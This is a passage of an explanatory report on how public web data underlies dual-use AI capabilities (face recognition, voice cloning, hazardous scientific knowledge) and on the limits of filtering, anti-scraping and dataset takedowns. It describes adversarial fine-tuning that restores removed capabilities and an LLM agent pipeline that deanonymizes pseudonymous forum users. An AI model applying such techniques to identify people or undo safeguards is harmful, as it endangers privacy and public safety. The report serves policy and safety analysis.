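# Public web data and dual-use AI capabilities: how far the data drives them, and whether restricting it works

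## Public web data, dual-use capabilities and three ways of restricting data

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. Face-matching software can help police identify a missing child or help a stalker learn a passer-by's name. Voice-cloning software can restore a patient's lost voice or imitate someone's daughter on the telephone. A language model that teaches virology to students might also teach a would-be attacker. Developers built many of these systems largely from public web data, meaning text, images, audio and scientific records that anyone can collect from the open internet. Restricting that data might therefore limit these capabilities, and AI developers, website owners and dataset publishers have all tried it.

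Restricting training data appeals to developers because it could spare them a difficult choice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which proposes giving different users different parts of one model, describes this choice as all-or-nothing: releasing a dual-use model invites misuse, while withholding it forfeits the benefits. Developers could avoid the choice by training a model that never acquires the dangerous knowledge, at least if that knowledge can be cleanly separated from the rest.

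In this literature, misuse means deliberate harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Because people disagree about what counts as harmful, they keep to cases that most people would recognise. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses a narrower category in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The guideline covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A specialised face matcher is usually smaller than that, though NIST acknowledges that small models can also do harm.

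Data can be public without anyone having given permission for its use. *MiST* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity work trained partly on public sources, cautions that public availability does not necessarily carry a right to redistribute. The people who appear in public data also did not always publish it themselves. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe an artist who searched LAION-5B, a large open dataset of web images, and found photographs that she believed were part of her private medical record. She suspected that someone had taken them from her late doctor's files.

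Hazard knowledge is technical knowledge, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, that could help someone cause mass harm. It has no clear boundary with ordinary technical knowledge. The skill that lets a model find a flaw in a program is useful for both repairing and exploiting it, and much of ordinary microbiology is closely related to knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.

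### From collected text to a released model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect examples from across the internet, clean them and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model gains most of its broad knowledge during pretraining.

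Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Someone might also fine-tune a model to try to restore an ability that the developer removed or suppressed. This is called adversarial fine-tuning.

How much a developer can do about that depends on how the model is released. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor them, refuse some and cut off offenders. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Such models can "be freely modified and fine-tuned", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the protections that closed developers rely on: special training, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of usage policies. Screening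 and enforcement happen outside the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without either, and no one can recall the weights after release.

This is why data restriction gets so much attention in discussions of open-weight models. A model trained to refuse a question still has the knowledge to answer it, whereas a model trained on restricted data may lack that knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. That claim only compares curation with other safeguards, several of which are weak, so it doesn't establish how hard curation is to undo.

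### Three roles that data can play

An AI system can rely on up to three kinds of data, and restricting one may not affect the others. Training data is the material from which a model learns a general skill. Reference data is material that the system looks up when someone uses it, such as a database of named faces or the results of a web search. The target sample is the photo, recording or text that a user gives the system so that it can identify or imitate a particular person.

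Face search uses all three. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools for resisting face recognition, makes the same division into training, reference and query images. Other papers use different terms. *LowKey* (2021), for example, calls reference images the "gallery" and the query a "probe". Suppose a man photographs a stranger, Anna, in the street and wants to know who she is.

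Long before the picture was taken, a developer gathered photos of other people, typically millions of them, labeled by person. The developer used them to train a feature extractor, a network $f$ that turns a face into a list of numbers. Training pushes the lists for photos of the same person close together and the lists for different people apart. According to Wenger and colleagues, the photos come from a mix of academic datasets, companies' own collections and social media.

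Next, an operator builds the database by running $f$ over photos of known people and storing each resulting list with a name, as Clearview AI did with billions of scraped images. The database can also work without names. *Protego* (2025) considers one that stores each face with a snapshot of the web page where it appeared, so that a match leads to a page that identifies the person. The operator does not need to train a model either. *FoggySight* (2020) describes a company that downloads a ready-made model and then scrapes the photos it wants to search.

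The street photo $a$ now goes through the same extractor, and the system compares the result with every stored photo $b$. It declares a match when the similarity reaches a threshold:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle \ge \tau$$

The operator sets $\tau$ by deciding how many false matches to tolerate. At a rate of one false match per 10,000 comparisons between different people, searching a database of a billion faces would produce about 100,000 wrong candidates, so a large search needs a much higher threshold or has to show only the closest few results. If one of Anna's photos is in the database and scores high enough, the search gives the man her name.

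Now suppose Anna gets one picture of herself deleted. What that achieves depends on where the picture was.

Deleting a person's images from the training data changes almost nothing, because the extractor learned to compare faces in general and works on people who were never in its training set. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer answering a legal request to be forgotten could delete all of a person's images, retrain from scratch and still have a model that recognises that person. To make someone unrecognisable, the developer has to use images of that person to train the model to fail on their face.

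If the picture was in the reference database, deleting it from there can matter a great deal. If it was her only entry, the search can no longer return a correct match. But a second photo, perhaps one that a friend posted, is enough to restore the match. Deleting the original from a website does not remove the operator's copy or the list of numbers computed from it, and deleting it from one company's database does not remove it from a rival's.

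The street photo is the target sample. Deleting it would stop this one search, but it is on the man's phone and he can take another photo. Wenger and colleagues note that some operators add query images to the database after identifying them, so a target sample becomes reference data for the next search.

Other capabilities use the roles differently.

| Capability | Training data | Reference data | Target sample |
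|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a face | Labelled photos of many people | Faces stored with names or web pages | A photo of the stranger |
| Copying a voice | Recordings of many speakers | Usually none | A recording of the person to imitate |
| Explaining hazardous science | Papers, textbooks, other web text | Pages the system finds by searching | None |

Voice copying is a form of what Lee and colleagues call distortion, the spreading of false information about a person. They distinguish this from identification, which links data to a person's identity. Voice copying doesn't rely on a database, so restrictions can target only the bulk recordings and recordings of the victim's own voice. For hazardous knowledge, reference data complicates restriction because a developer may remove a subject from pretraining and then connect the model to a search engine that returns pages about it.

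### Who can restrict the data

Pretraining data filtering requires a willing developer, because nobody outside the company can do it. Before training, the developer chooses a forget domain (the subject to remove) and a retain domain (the subjects to leave intact), runs a classifier over the collected material and discards what it flags. NIST gives biological sequence data as an example of material to exclude. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that pretraining datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of catching every harmful document, and that removing a capability may also remove something customers want, such as coding skill.

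Publishers, from large platforms to individuals with a homepage, can apply anti-scraping measures. A platform can limit how fast or how much each visitor downloads, and try to recognise automated visitors by their behaviour. Wenger and colleagues point out that such systems cost money and sometimes block real people. A publisher can also allow scraping but make the data less useful, for instance by altering a photo slightly so that a face model computes misleading numbers from it. Individuals can do this before they post. Because these measures act when data is collected, they can protect both training data and reference data, but only if no one has collected the material yet.

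In a dataset takedown, the maker or host of a published dataset withdraws it. This restricts data at a later stage, when it is distributed. Many researchers download datasets that someone else assembled and never scrape their own, so withdrawing a popular one could in principle affect many projects at once. A takedown does not remove copies that researchers have already downloaded, or derivative datasets, which copy, clean, relabel or extend the original under another name.

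None of the three restrictions stops a developer who already has a copy of the data from using it. They can choose not to filter it, do not need to scrape it again, and keep their copy after a takedown. A court or regulator with legal authority over the developer may be able to compel deletion, but publishers and dataset makers have no such authority.

### The case for restriction as four claims

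Anderljung and Hazell count data among the four inputs to an AI capability, along with computing power, algorithmic insight and talent. They regard interventions on inputs as blunt because these come long before anyone commits a harmful act. A dataset's publisher, for example, does not know what its eventual users intend. Later measures, such as blocking fraudulent messages or prosecuting offenders, can take the circumstances into account, so restricting data needs a strong justification.

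1. The capability depends on the data.
2. Restriction keeps the data from those who would misuse it.
3. The lost capability cannot be cheaply regained.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the loss to legitimate use.

Records of the data used to build a system are weak evidence that the system depends on that data. They show that a developer used certain photos or papers, but the developer might have done as well with others. A better test is to train otherwise identical models with and without the material and compare them.

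Whether restriction keeps data from misusers depends on who they are. The man with Anna's photo doesn't scrape websites himself because he can pay a company that already has, so a restriction would have to stop the company. Measurements of blocked crawlers and searches for surviving copies of withdrawn datasets help show whether it would. An attacker looking for hazardous knowledge might read research papers instead of using AI. For this attacker, the useful evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. This comparison matters because, as NIST stresses, the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that the model adds.

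The claim that filtered capabilities are easy to recover calls for adversarial testing. Researchers fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject or give it documents to consult, and record the resources needed to restore the ability. Whether those requirements are a serious obstacle depends on who is trying to restore it.

For the last claim, Anderljung and Hazell offer some arithmetic, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff:

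$$\text{Tradeoff} = \text{Value Ratio} \times \text{Targetedness Ratio}$$

The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly an intervention reduces that harm with how strongly it reduces that benefit. The original verbal definition inverts this second ratio, but the formula and the rest of the argument treat a higher figure as better. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the intervention prevents more harm than benefit.

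Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the harm from a capability is a tenth of its benefit, and a filter prevents 80% of the harm while losing 2% of the benefit. The ratios are 0.1 and 40, and their product is 4, so the filter is well worth having. Now suppose most attackers recover the capability by fine-tuning, so that the filter prevents only 4% of the harm. The product drops to 0.2, and the filter is no longer worth having, although it removes the same documents as before. The fourth claim therefore depends on the other three, because if any of them fails, restricting the data prevents less harm while legitimate users lose just as much.

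Real-world effects are much harder to measure, especially harm. NIST observes that realistically imitating an attacker may itself be dangerous or unethical, so researchers instead use question-and-answer tests, harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and single steps of a longer process. A good score on such a test may not predict performance under real conditions, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver the result.

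## Records of the data behind face recognition, voice cloning and hazard knowledge

The most accessible evidence that these capabilities depend on public web data is in researchers' papers describing their datasets, developers' technical reports, and the findings of regulators who questioned companies. These records are detailed for face recognition, less complete for voice cloning, and sparse for hazard knowledge.

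### From photo shoots to web searches

Face recognition began with police photographs. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, used a computer to match a suspect's picture against a book of mugshots, at about 40 pictures an hour. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) traces the field's later development by surveying 133 face datasets that appeared between 1976 and 2019.

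In the early decades of face recognition, researchers who wanted pictures of faces usually had to take them. They hired models and photographers, controlled the lighting and labelled the pictures by hand. The largest such effort of its time was FERET, which the US Defense Department and NIST funded with $6.5 million. Its 15 photo sessions between 1993 and 1996 produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people, at a cost of about $460 per image if all the money went into the pictures.

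In 2007 a dataset called Labeled Faces in the Wild offered about 13,000 photos from the web as an alternative to photos staged for research. The field calls such unstaged material "in the wild". These photos vary in pose, lighting and expression, and face recognition had lacked that variety. Until then a scarf, a new expression or a change in the light could defeat a system. Web photos were also far cheaper than staged ones. Other researchers soon collected faces from Google image search, YouTube and Flickr, often without the consent of the people shown.

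The datasets then grew quickly. Raji and Fried found that the average dataset held about 2,000 images before 1996, 46,000 between 2007 and 2014, and 2.6 million after 2014, when neural networks became the dominant method and researchers came to believe they needed far more data. The last average is somewhat misleading because a single dataset of 50 million images accounts for about two-fifths of it, but even one million photographs would have been too expensive to take at FERET's prices.

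Researchers gave up some control when they moved from photographing people to collecting images from the web. Papers on the older, photographed datasets often discuss consent and image rights. With web collections, obtaining consent and recording who was in the pictures became unmanageable.

### How Microsoft made MS-Celeb-1M

MS-Celeb-1M shows how little work it can take to build a very large face dataset. In *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), Guo, Zhang and three colleagues at Microsoft Research say they wanted to narrow the gap between the data available to academics and the much larger private collections at Facebook and Google. They started with Freebase, a public knowledge base of more than 50 million topics, ranked its entries for real people by how often they appeared on the web, and kept the top million names. For the first 100,000 names, they retrieved about 100 pictures each from popular search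 engines. They then cropped the faces and published about 10 million images as the largest public face dataset.

The researchers did not check these labels by hand. One picture labelled as Steve Jobs was a composite of Jobs and Ashton Kutcher, who played him in a film. The researchers left such errors in, partly because neural networks tolerate some mislabelled examples and partly because there were too many pictures to check. They did label about 30,000 images themselves for a separate test set, which took hundreds of hours. At that pace, the training set would have taken over 300 times as long.

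The unchecked pictures were good enough to train a face recognition network, which offered a name for 72.8% of ordinary test photos and got 95% of those names right. Only about three-quarters of the people in the test set were in the training data, and this network could not name anyone else, so it could hardly have done much better. The same pictures can also be used to train a general feature extractor.

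The published counts vary a little. *A Proximity-Aware Hierarchical Clustering of Faces* (2017), which used the dataset to test a method for sorting faces, gives 8,456,240 images of 99,892 people, or about 85 images per person.

Microsoft used the term "celebrity" loosely. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey found 798 people in the dataset whose Wikipedia biographies mention journalism. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that the dataset also contained activists, academics and critics of surveillance, including the artist Ai Weiwei, who appeared in 220 images. Microsoft published the remaining 900,000 names without pictures. Researchers at a joint laboratory of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, used names from the list as search queries and collected about 7 million more images of another 285,000 people.

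Microsoft offered the dataset for non-commercial research only, and withdrew it in 2019. By then Microsoft's own staff had used it, as had researchers at Canon, Hitachi, Huawei, IBM, Megvii, SenseTime and China's National University of Defense Technology. OrionStar, a Beijing company, won a 2017 competition based on the dataset and publicized its score in a press release.

Harvey's evidence for this comes from research papers. In *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (2021), an essay for the collection *Practicing Sovereignty*, he explains that he counted a paper only if its authors would have needed to download the images. He excluded passing mentions and papers that only used a model someone else had trained on the data. This method probably undercounts users, since it misses companies that publish nothing. It also provides little evidence about products.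 For example, a 2018 Huawei paper reports training face recognition algorithms on MS-Celeb-1M, but that doesn't establish that any system Huawei sold contained the resulting model.

### Clearview AI's database

Regulators have published the best description of the system behind Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches to police and other government agencies. *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc.* (2021), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada with three provincial regulators, describes how the company said the system works.

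Clearview's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, searches public pages for pictures of faces and saves each picture with the page's link and any title and description. Press reports named Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Twitter and Venmo among the sources. A feature extractor then reduces each face to 512 numbers, which Clearview stores with a pointer to the picture. The company keeps the pictures indefinitely. It told the regulators that it collects nothing behind privacy settings and that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

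When a police officer uploads a photo, Clearview's system compares it with every face in the database and returns thumbnails that appear to match, each with a link to the page where Clearview found the picture. The company said that it holds no names, addresses or birth dates. The officer learns who the person is by following the link, so identification depends on both Clearview's copy of the picture and the information on that page. Clearview said that, unlike some operators, it stores uploaded photos separately and doesn't show them in later results.

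Clearview AI's database held more than 3 billion images in early 2021. It reached 40 billion in November 2023 and 50 billion by June 2024, according to the company's chief executive, cited in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. A February 2026 contract gave US Customs and Border Protection access to more than 60 billion, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). The highest figure, more than 70 billion, comes from Biometric Update's undated company profile, *Clearview AI*. These numbers are essentially the company's own, though a British court, the Upper Tribunal, also described the database as holding "tens of billions" of images in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The figures count images rather than people, and one person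 who is active on social media may account for hundreds.

All of these pictures are reference data. The network that compares them also needed training data, and the record of that data is much less clear. One clue involves MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) introduced it as a million Flickr photos of more than 690,000 people, all under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. A later training version held about 4.75 million faces, and most of the licences did not allow commercial use. According to Harvey's essay, the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill learned through a public records request that Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, had been a MegaFace user. This doesn't establish what he used it for, or whether it contributed to the network that Clearview sells.

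Clearview has continued to develop the system despite penalties from privacy regulators. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes an experimental tool that could match a face and then automatically research the person's online identity, background and associates. The public web would then supply both the match and much of the information about the person.

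### From audiobooks to podcasts and video

*Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) proposes defining voice cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system. Few-shot cloning fine-tunes the system on a recording of the target lasting from a few seconds to five minutes. Zero-shot cloning requires no fine-tuning. A component such as a speaker encoder extracts the voice's characteristics from a short clip, and the system then speaks any text in a similar voice. Modern zero-shot systems need a clip of only 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a study that used cloned voices to improve speech recognition for children.

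A voice cloning system can imitate someone from a short clip because it has already learned from many other speakers. For years, audiobooks were the main public source of these training recordings. Volunteers for the LibriVox project read out-of-copyright books aloud and release the recordings into the public domain, giving researchers clear speech with matching text. Microsoft's VALL-E, a 2023 model that could imitate a speaker from a three-second clip, learned from about 60,000 hours of such recordings.

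However, people reading a novel aloud don't sound much like people talking, and developers wanted systems that could do both. *Emilia* (2024) describes a dataset of 101,654 hours of speech in six languages, taken from video platforms and podcasts, including talk shows, interviews, debates and sports commentary. Online conversation doesn't come with a script, so the dataset's makers built an automatic pipeline that transcribes recordings with speech-recognition software. The pipeline could turn almost any recording of speech into training data, and *Emilia* (2025) extended the collection to 216,000 hours.

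A successor, *Emilia2* (2026), appeared in November 2026 and describes 229,000 hours of audio in 41 languages. Film and television commentary makes up nearly a fifth of it, and the rest includes podcasts, livestreams, public talks and games. The dataset offers its recordings in three forms, as short utterances, long monologues and dialogues, which together total 398,467 hours. Quoting that total as the size of the source material would overstate it by about 70%.

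Developers of finished systems disclose less than the makers of datasets. OmniVoice, the system in the study of children's speech, was trained on 581,000 hours of what that study calls "multilingual open data" and supports more than 600 languages. The data is "open" in the sense that others can obtain the recordings, which doesn't mean that the speakers agreed to this use. *AuK Technical Report* (2026), on an open speech model from September 2026, gives a total of 1.95 million hours of "effective audio supervision", which may not be the same as hours of distinct recordings. Its description of the speech corpus mostly covers cleaning. The developers separated voices from other sounds, scored the quality, verified the speaker and compared transcripts from several recognition systems. An outsider can learn from this how to prepare a corpus, but would struggle to work out whose voices are in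 it.

As with faces, it makes little difference to most victims of voice cloning whether their voices are in the training data, because an imitator needs only a few seconds of their speech.

### Hazardous text in general training corpora

The data behind hazard knowledge is less well documented because developers mostly collect it along with unrelated text. Much of a language model's pretraining text comes from web crawls, which are bulk copies of web pages. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes such copies for anyone to use. A crawl picks up encyclopedia articles about pathogens, lecture notes and security blogs together with recipes and football results. Developers often add collections of scientific papers. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, combined Common Crawl pages with full papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research,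 and computer code from GitHub.

A model trained on a corpus with a list of sources like this has almost certainly processed a good deal of microbiology and computer security, but the list doesn't show how much of that text was hazardous. That depends on the definition of hazardous. The share is presumably tiny if only explicit instructions for causing harm count, and far larger if all of virology does, though students and vaccine researchers need most of that material. The closest thing to a measurement is the share of documents that a developer's filter flags, which depends on how strict the filter is as well as on what the corpus contains.

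Even an agreed count of documents would be an imperfect guide to what a model could learn. The same fact may appear in a review article, a textbook chapter and hundreds of abstracts, so removing most of the copies may not remove the knowledge. A model might also combine facts from several papers that would not worry a reviewer individually. For the most capable closed models, there is usually no public corpus to examine, so the claim that their hazard knowledge comes from public data is mostly an inference. It is a strong inference, because these models can answer questions about the published literature and their developers say they train on large parts of the web.

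### Data from other sources

Some of the best face recognition systems owed little to scraping. In 2014, Facebook's researchers trained DeepFace on four million of its users' photos, showing more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, close to human performance, two years before MS-Celeb-1M existed. Google trained a system on 200 million photos of 8 million people, about 20 times as many images as Microsoft later published in MS-Celeb-1M. Companies that host their users' photos don't need to scrape them. DeepFace's developers did use web photos to measure its accuracy, because Labeled Faces in the Wild is a public dataset of them.

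Governments hold large collections too. By 2013 NIST's test for face recognition vendors used 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people. The test's sources included a US archive of visa photos from Mexico, and other government datasets contain mugshots. Those 14.4 million people make up about four-fifths of everyone in Raji and Fried's survey, so government sources account for more people in the survey than the web does, though not for more datasets. NIST uses the photos to evaluate algorithms, so they are not evidence of what vendors trained on, but a state with visa and police files could assemble a large training set without using the web.

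Other researchers took their own images of people. At Duke University, eight surveillance cameras filmed 2,000 students walking between classes, and more than 100 papers later used the footage. A team at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed over 1,700 people from an office window with a telephoto lens. Both datasets raise concerns about consent, even though the images were not collected from the web.

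Data from people who agreed to take part is usually much scarcer. Volunteers posed for some of the early face datasets, and researchers sometimes paid people to contribute pictures. For speech, *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* uses two collections of real children's voices, made for clinical or research purposes. One contains 9.5 hours from 116 children and the other 167.8 hours from 567. Both are tiny compared with OmniVoice's 581,000 hours. A company with enough money could hire many more speakers or license a broadcaster's archive, so the gap in size reflects developers' convenience at least as much as their needs.

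Synthetic data often still depends on public data, because the program that generates it learned from such data. The same study cloned 80 children's voices and generated 200 sentences in each, to give a speech recogniser more training examples than the real recordings provided. It generated them with OmniVoice, which was trained on 581,000 hours of open data. Similarly, researchers at NVIDIA, the chipmaker, built a dataset of Flickr portraits for experiments in generating artificial faces, and a generator trained on it can produce such faces only because it has learned from photos of real people. Faces rendered from 3D scans of paid volunteers would avoid the need for public photos, but at a cost closer to that of a photo shoot.

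These records show that public web data was sufficient, but not that it was necessary, because developers use whatever adequate data is easiest to get. MS-Celeb-1M's history would look the same whether Microsoft's researchers had no alternative or found it easier to search for photos than to take them. The records do suggest that necessity depends on who is building the system. In 2014, Facebook could manage without scraped training photos, but a university laboratory or a start-up would have found it much harder.

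Whether one source can replace another also depends on how the data is used. Almost any large and varied set of faces can train a feature extractor. A reference database is harder to replace, because it has to contain the person being searched for and information that identifies them. A passport file covers one country's passport holders and a platform covers its own users, but neither is open to a private company that wants to identify strangers from anywhere. Clearview took its 70 billion pictures from the public web and probably could not have found them elsewhere.

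## Experiments on identifying people and copying voices

Experiments can test how well a system would work without particular data, which records don't show. Researchers have compared people whose faces or voices were in the training data with people whose weren't, and found only a small difference in how well a system identifies or imitates them. The material supplied when the system is used affects the result far more.

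### How a model compares faces

ArcFace is an open-source face recognition model from 2019. Before it processes a photo, another program finds the face, lines up its features and crops it to 112 by 112 pixels. ArcFace then turns the crop into a vector of 512 numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. The individual numbers generally have no meaning that a person could name. What matters is the distance between two points:

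$$d(a,b)=\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{512}\bigl(f_i(a)-f_i(b)\bigr)^2}$$

A short distance suggests that two photos show the same person. If every vector has length 1, then $d(a,b)^2 = 2-2\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle$, so ranking photos by distance gives the same order as ranking them by the similarity score from the earlier example of Anna's photo.

Training gives these distances their meaning. FaceNet, which Google published in 2015, learned from photos in groups of three: an anchor $a$, another photo $p$ of the same person, and a photo $n$ of someone else. The training algorithm adjusted the network whenever this condition failed:

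$$d(a,p)^2+\alpha<d(a,n)^2$$

The constant $\alpha$ makes the network separate the two people by a clear margin. ArcFace's training works with angles between vectors but has the same aim.

### People inside and outside the training set

A face recognition network can recognize people who were not in its training data, but it might work better on people who were. Dulhanty and Wong (2020) tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, using a version of ArcFace trained on a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.2 million photos of 93,431 people. They selected 2,000 people from a second celebrity dataset, 1,000 whose names appeared in the training set and 1,000 whose names did not. Each group had 500 men and 500 women, with 50 photos per person.

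They then placed one photo of a person among about a million photos of other people and searched for it with each of that person's other 49 photos. Repeating this for every photo gave 2.45 million searches per group.

| Position of the hidden photo in the results | People in the training set | People outside it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| Among the first 10 | 90.82% | 86.58% |
| Among the first 100 | 92.72% | 89.22% |

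Being in the training set therefore raised the rate of correct first results by about four percentage points. Someone with no photos in the training data would still have been the first result in three out of four searches, even though the search database held only one photo of her among a million. Deleting that photo from the database would have reduced the rate to zero. Opting out of training protects people even less when a service shows several candidates, as Clearview's does, because the right photo was among the first ten results in 87% of searches for people outside the training set.

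Dulhanty and Wong object that none of the major open datasets they reviewed had been collected with informed consent, so people became easier to identify through a use of their photos that they never agreed to. This objection is fair even if the effect is small, and it was not so small for women, for whom the gap was 6.8 points, compared with 1.2 for men.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and those famous enough to be on Microsoft's list may have had clearer photos. Both datasets also came from web images of celebrities, so some of the test photos may have been in the training set. But matching people by name can miss alternative spellings, which would have put some people the model was trained on in the wrong group and made the gap look smaller. The study covers only one model. A cleaner experiment would train two models,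 one on data that includes a given set of people and one on the same data without them.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

People can also be identified from what they write. Someone posting under a pseudonym may mention a city in one comment and a former employer in another, and few people will fit both. Before large language models, matching such an account to a person took either structured data, such as film ratings, or hours of an investigator's time. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the work in two sets of experiments, reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

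The first experiment used an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then tried to identify each user. It named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the others.

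Precision is the share of the agent's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all the people sought whom it correctly identified:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{226}{226+25}\approx 90\%\qquad\text{Recall}=\frac{226}{338}\approx 67\%$$

A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, but this lowers its recall. Recall matters most to a stalker with one target, while precision matters more to anyone who wants to act on thousands of names without checking them, and to the strangers who might be wrongly named.

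Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent was less successful on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics with 72% precision and 9 of 36 people from a careers forum with 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues also tested it on people whose identities really were hidden. Anthropic, an AI company, had interviewed scientists about their work and published partly redacted transcripts. From 33 transcripts, the agent appears to have identified nine scientists, and it named two people who did not fit. The researchers had no list of the scientists' real names, so they had to judge these matches themselves.

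### The four-stage pipeline

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. In the second set of experiments, the researchers therefore replaced the web with a fixed database. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, again using no direct identifiers. Their system works in four stages.

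1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each account's posts into a short profile of the writer.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each profile into a vector, much as ArcFace does with a face, and the system shortlists the closest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted profiles in detail and picks the likeliest match or none. A stronger model checks its choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each proposed match a confidence score and discards those below a threshold.

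For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 statistical method that had linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Their version compares lists of attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Vector search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Full pipeline | 54.2% | 45.1% |

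The older method identified about one of the 987 people, while the full pipeline identified about 445, with four or five wrong answers. Both methods worked from the same public posts, and even the older one used a language model to extract the attributes from them. The improvement therefore came from better use of text that was already available.

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Posting less, or deleting old posts before anyone copies them, should therefore offer some protection.

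### How far the results carry over

The people in the main tests were probably easy to identify. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and may mention more about work and home than a careful user would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may make their recall figures too high. Their split Reddit profiles avoid this selection bias, but two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts might.

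They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when the evidence is thin. But precision also depends on how many of the people sought are in the database at all, and in the LinkedIn test all of them were. Let $\pi$ be the fraction who are. TPR is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, FMR is the share it matches to the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people with no account whom it matches to somebody anyway. Then:

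$$\text{Precision}(\pi)=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+\pi\,\text{FMR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

With hypothetical rates of 45%, 0.5% and 0.5%, precision is 99% if everyone sought has an account. If only one person in a hundred does, precision drops to 47%, meaning more than half of the matches are wrong.

An attacker can respond by setting a stricter threshold. Lermen and colleagues calculate from a set of Reddit accounts that their system could still find at least 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because 90% precision at those odds allows roughly one false match per million people without a matching account, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Finding no false matches among them would not establish a rate that low.

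The language models may also have memorised some of the posts during training. The researchers suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They argue that memory alone would not explain why letting the checking model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%. However, longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers, so memory's contribution is still unclear. Measuring it would require comparing two models, one trained with those forums and one without.

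The agent experiment shows that removing posts from training data wouldn't be enough, because an agent can look things up. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. Mireshghallah and Li also reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Less than 8% dealt with what models can infer, look up or piece together when someone uses them.

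### Copying a voice from a short clip

A zero-shot cloning system can treat the target's clip as the beginning of a recording and continue it with new words in the same voice. Or it can first condense the clip into a fixed set of numbers, as *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does with eight vectors of 768 numbers each.

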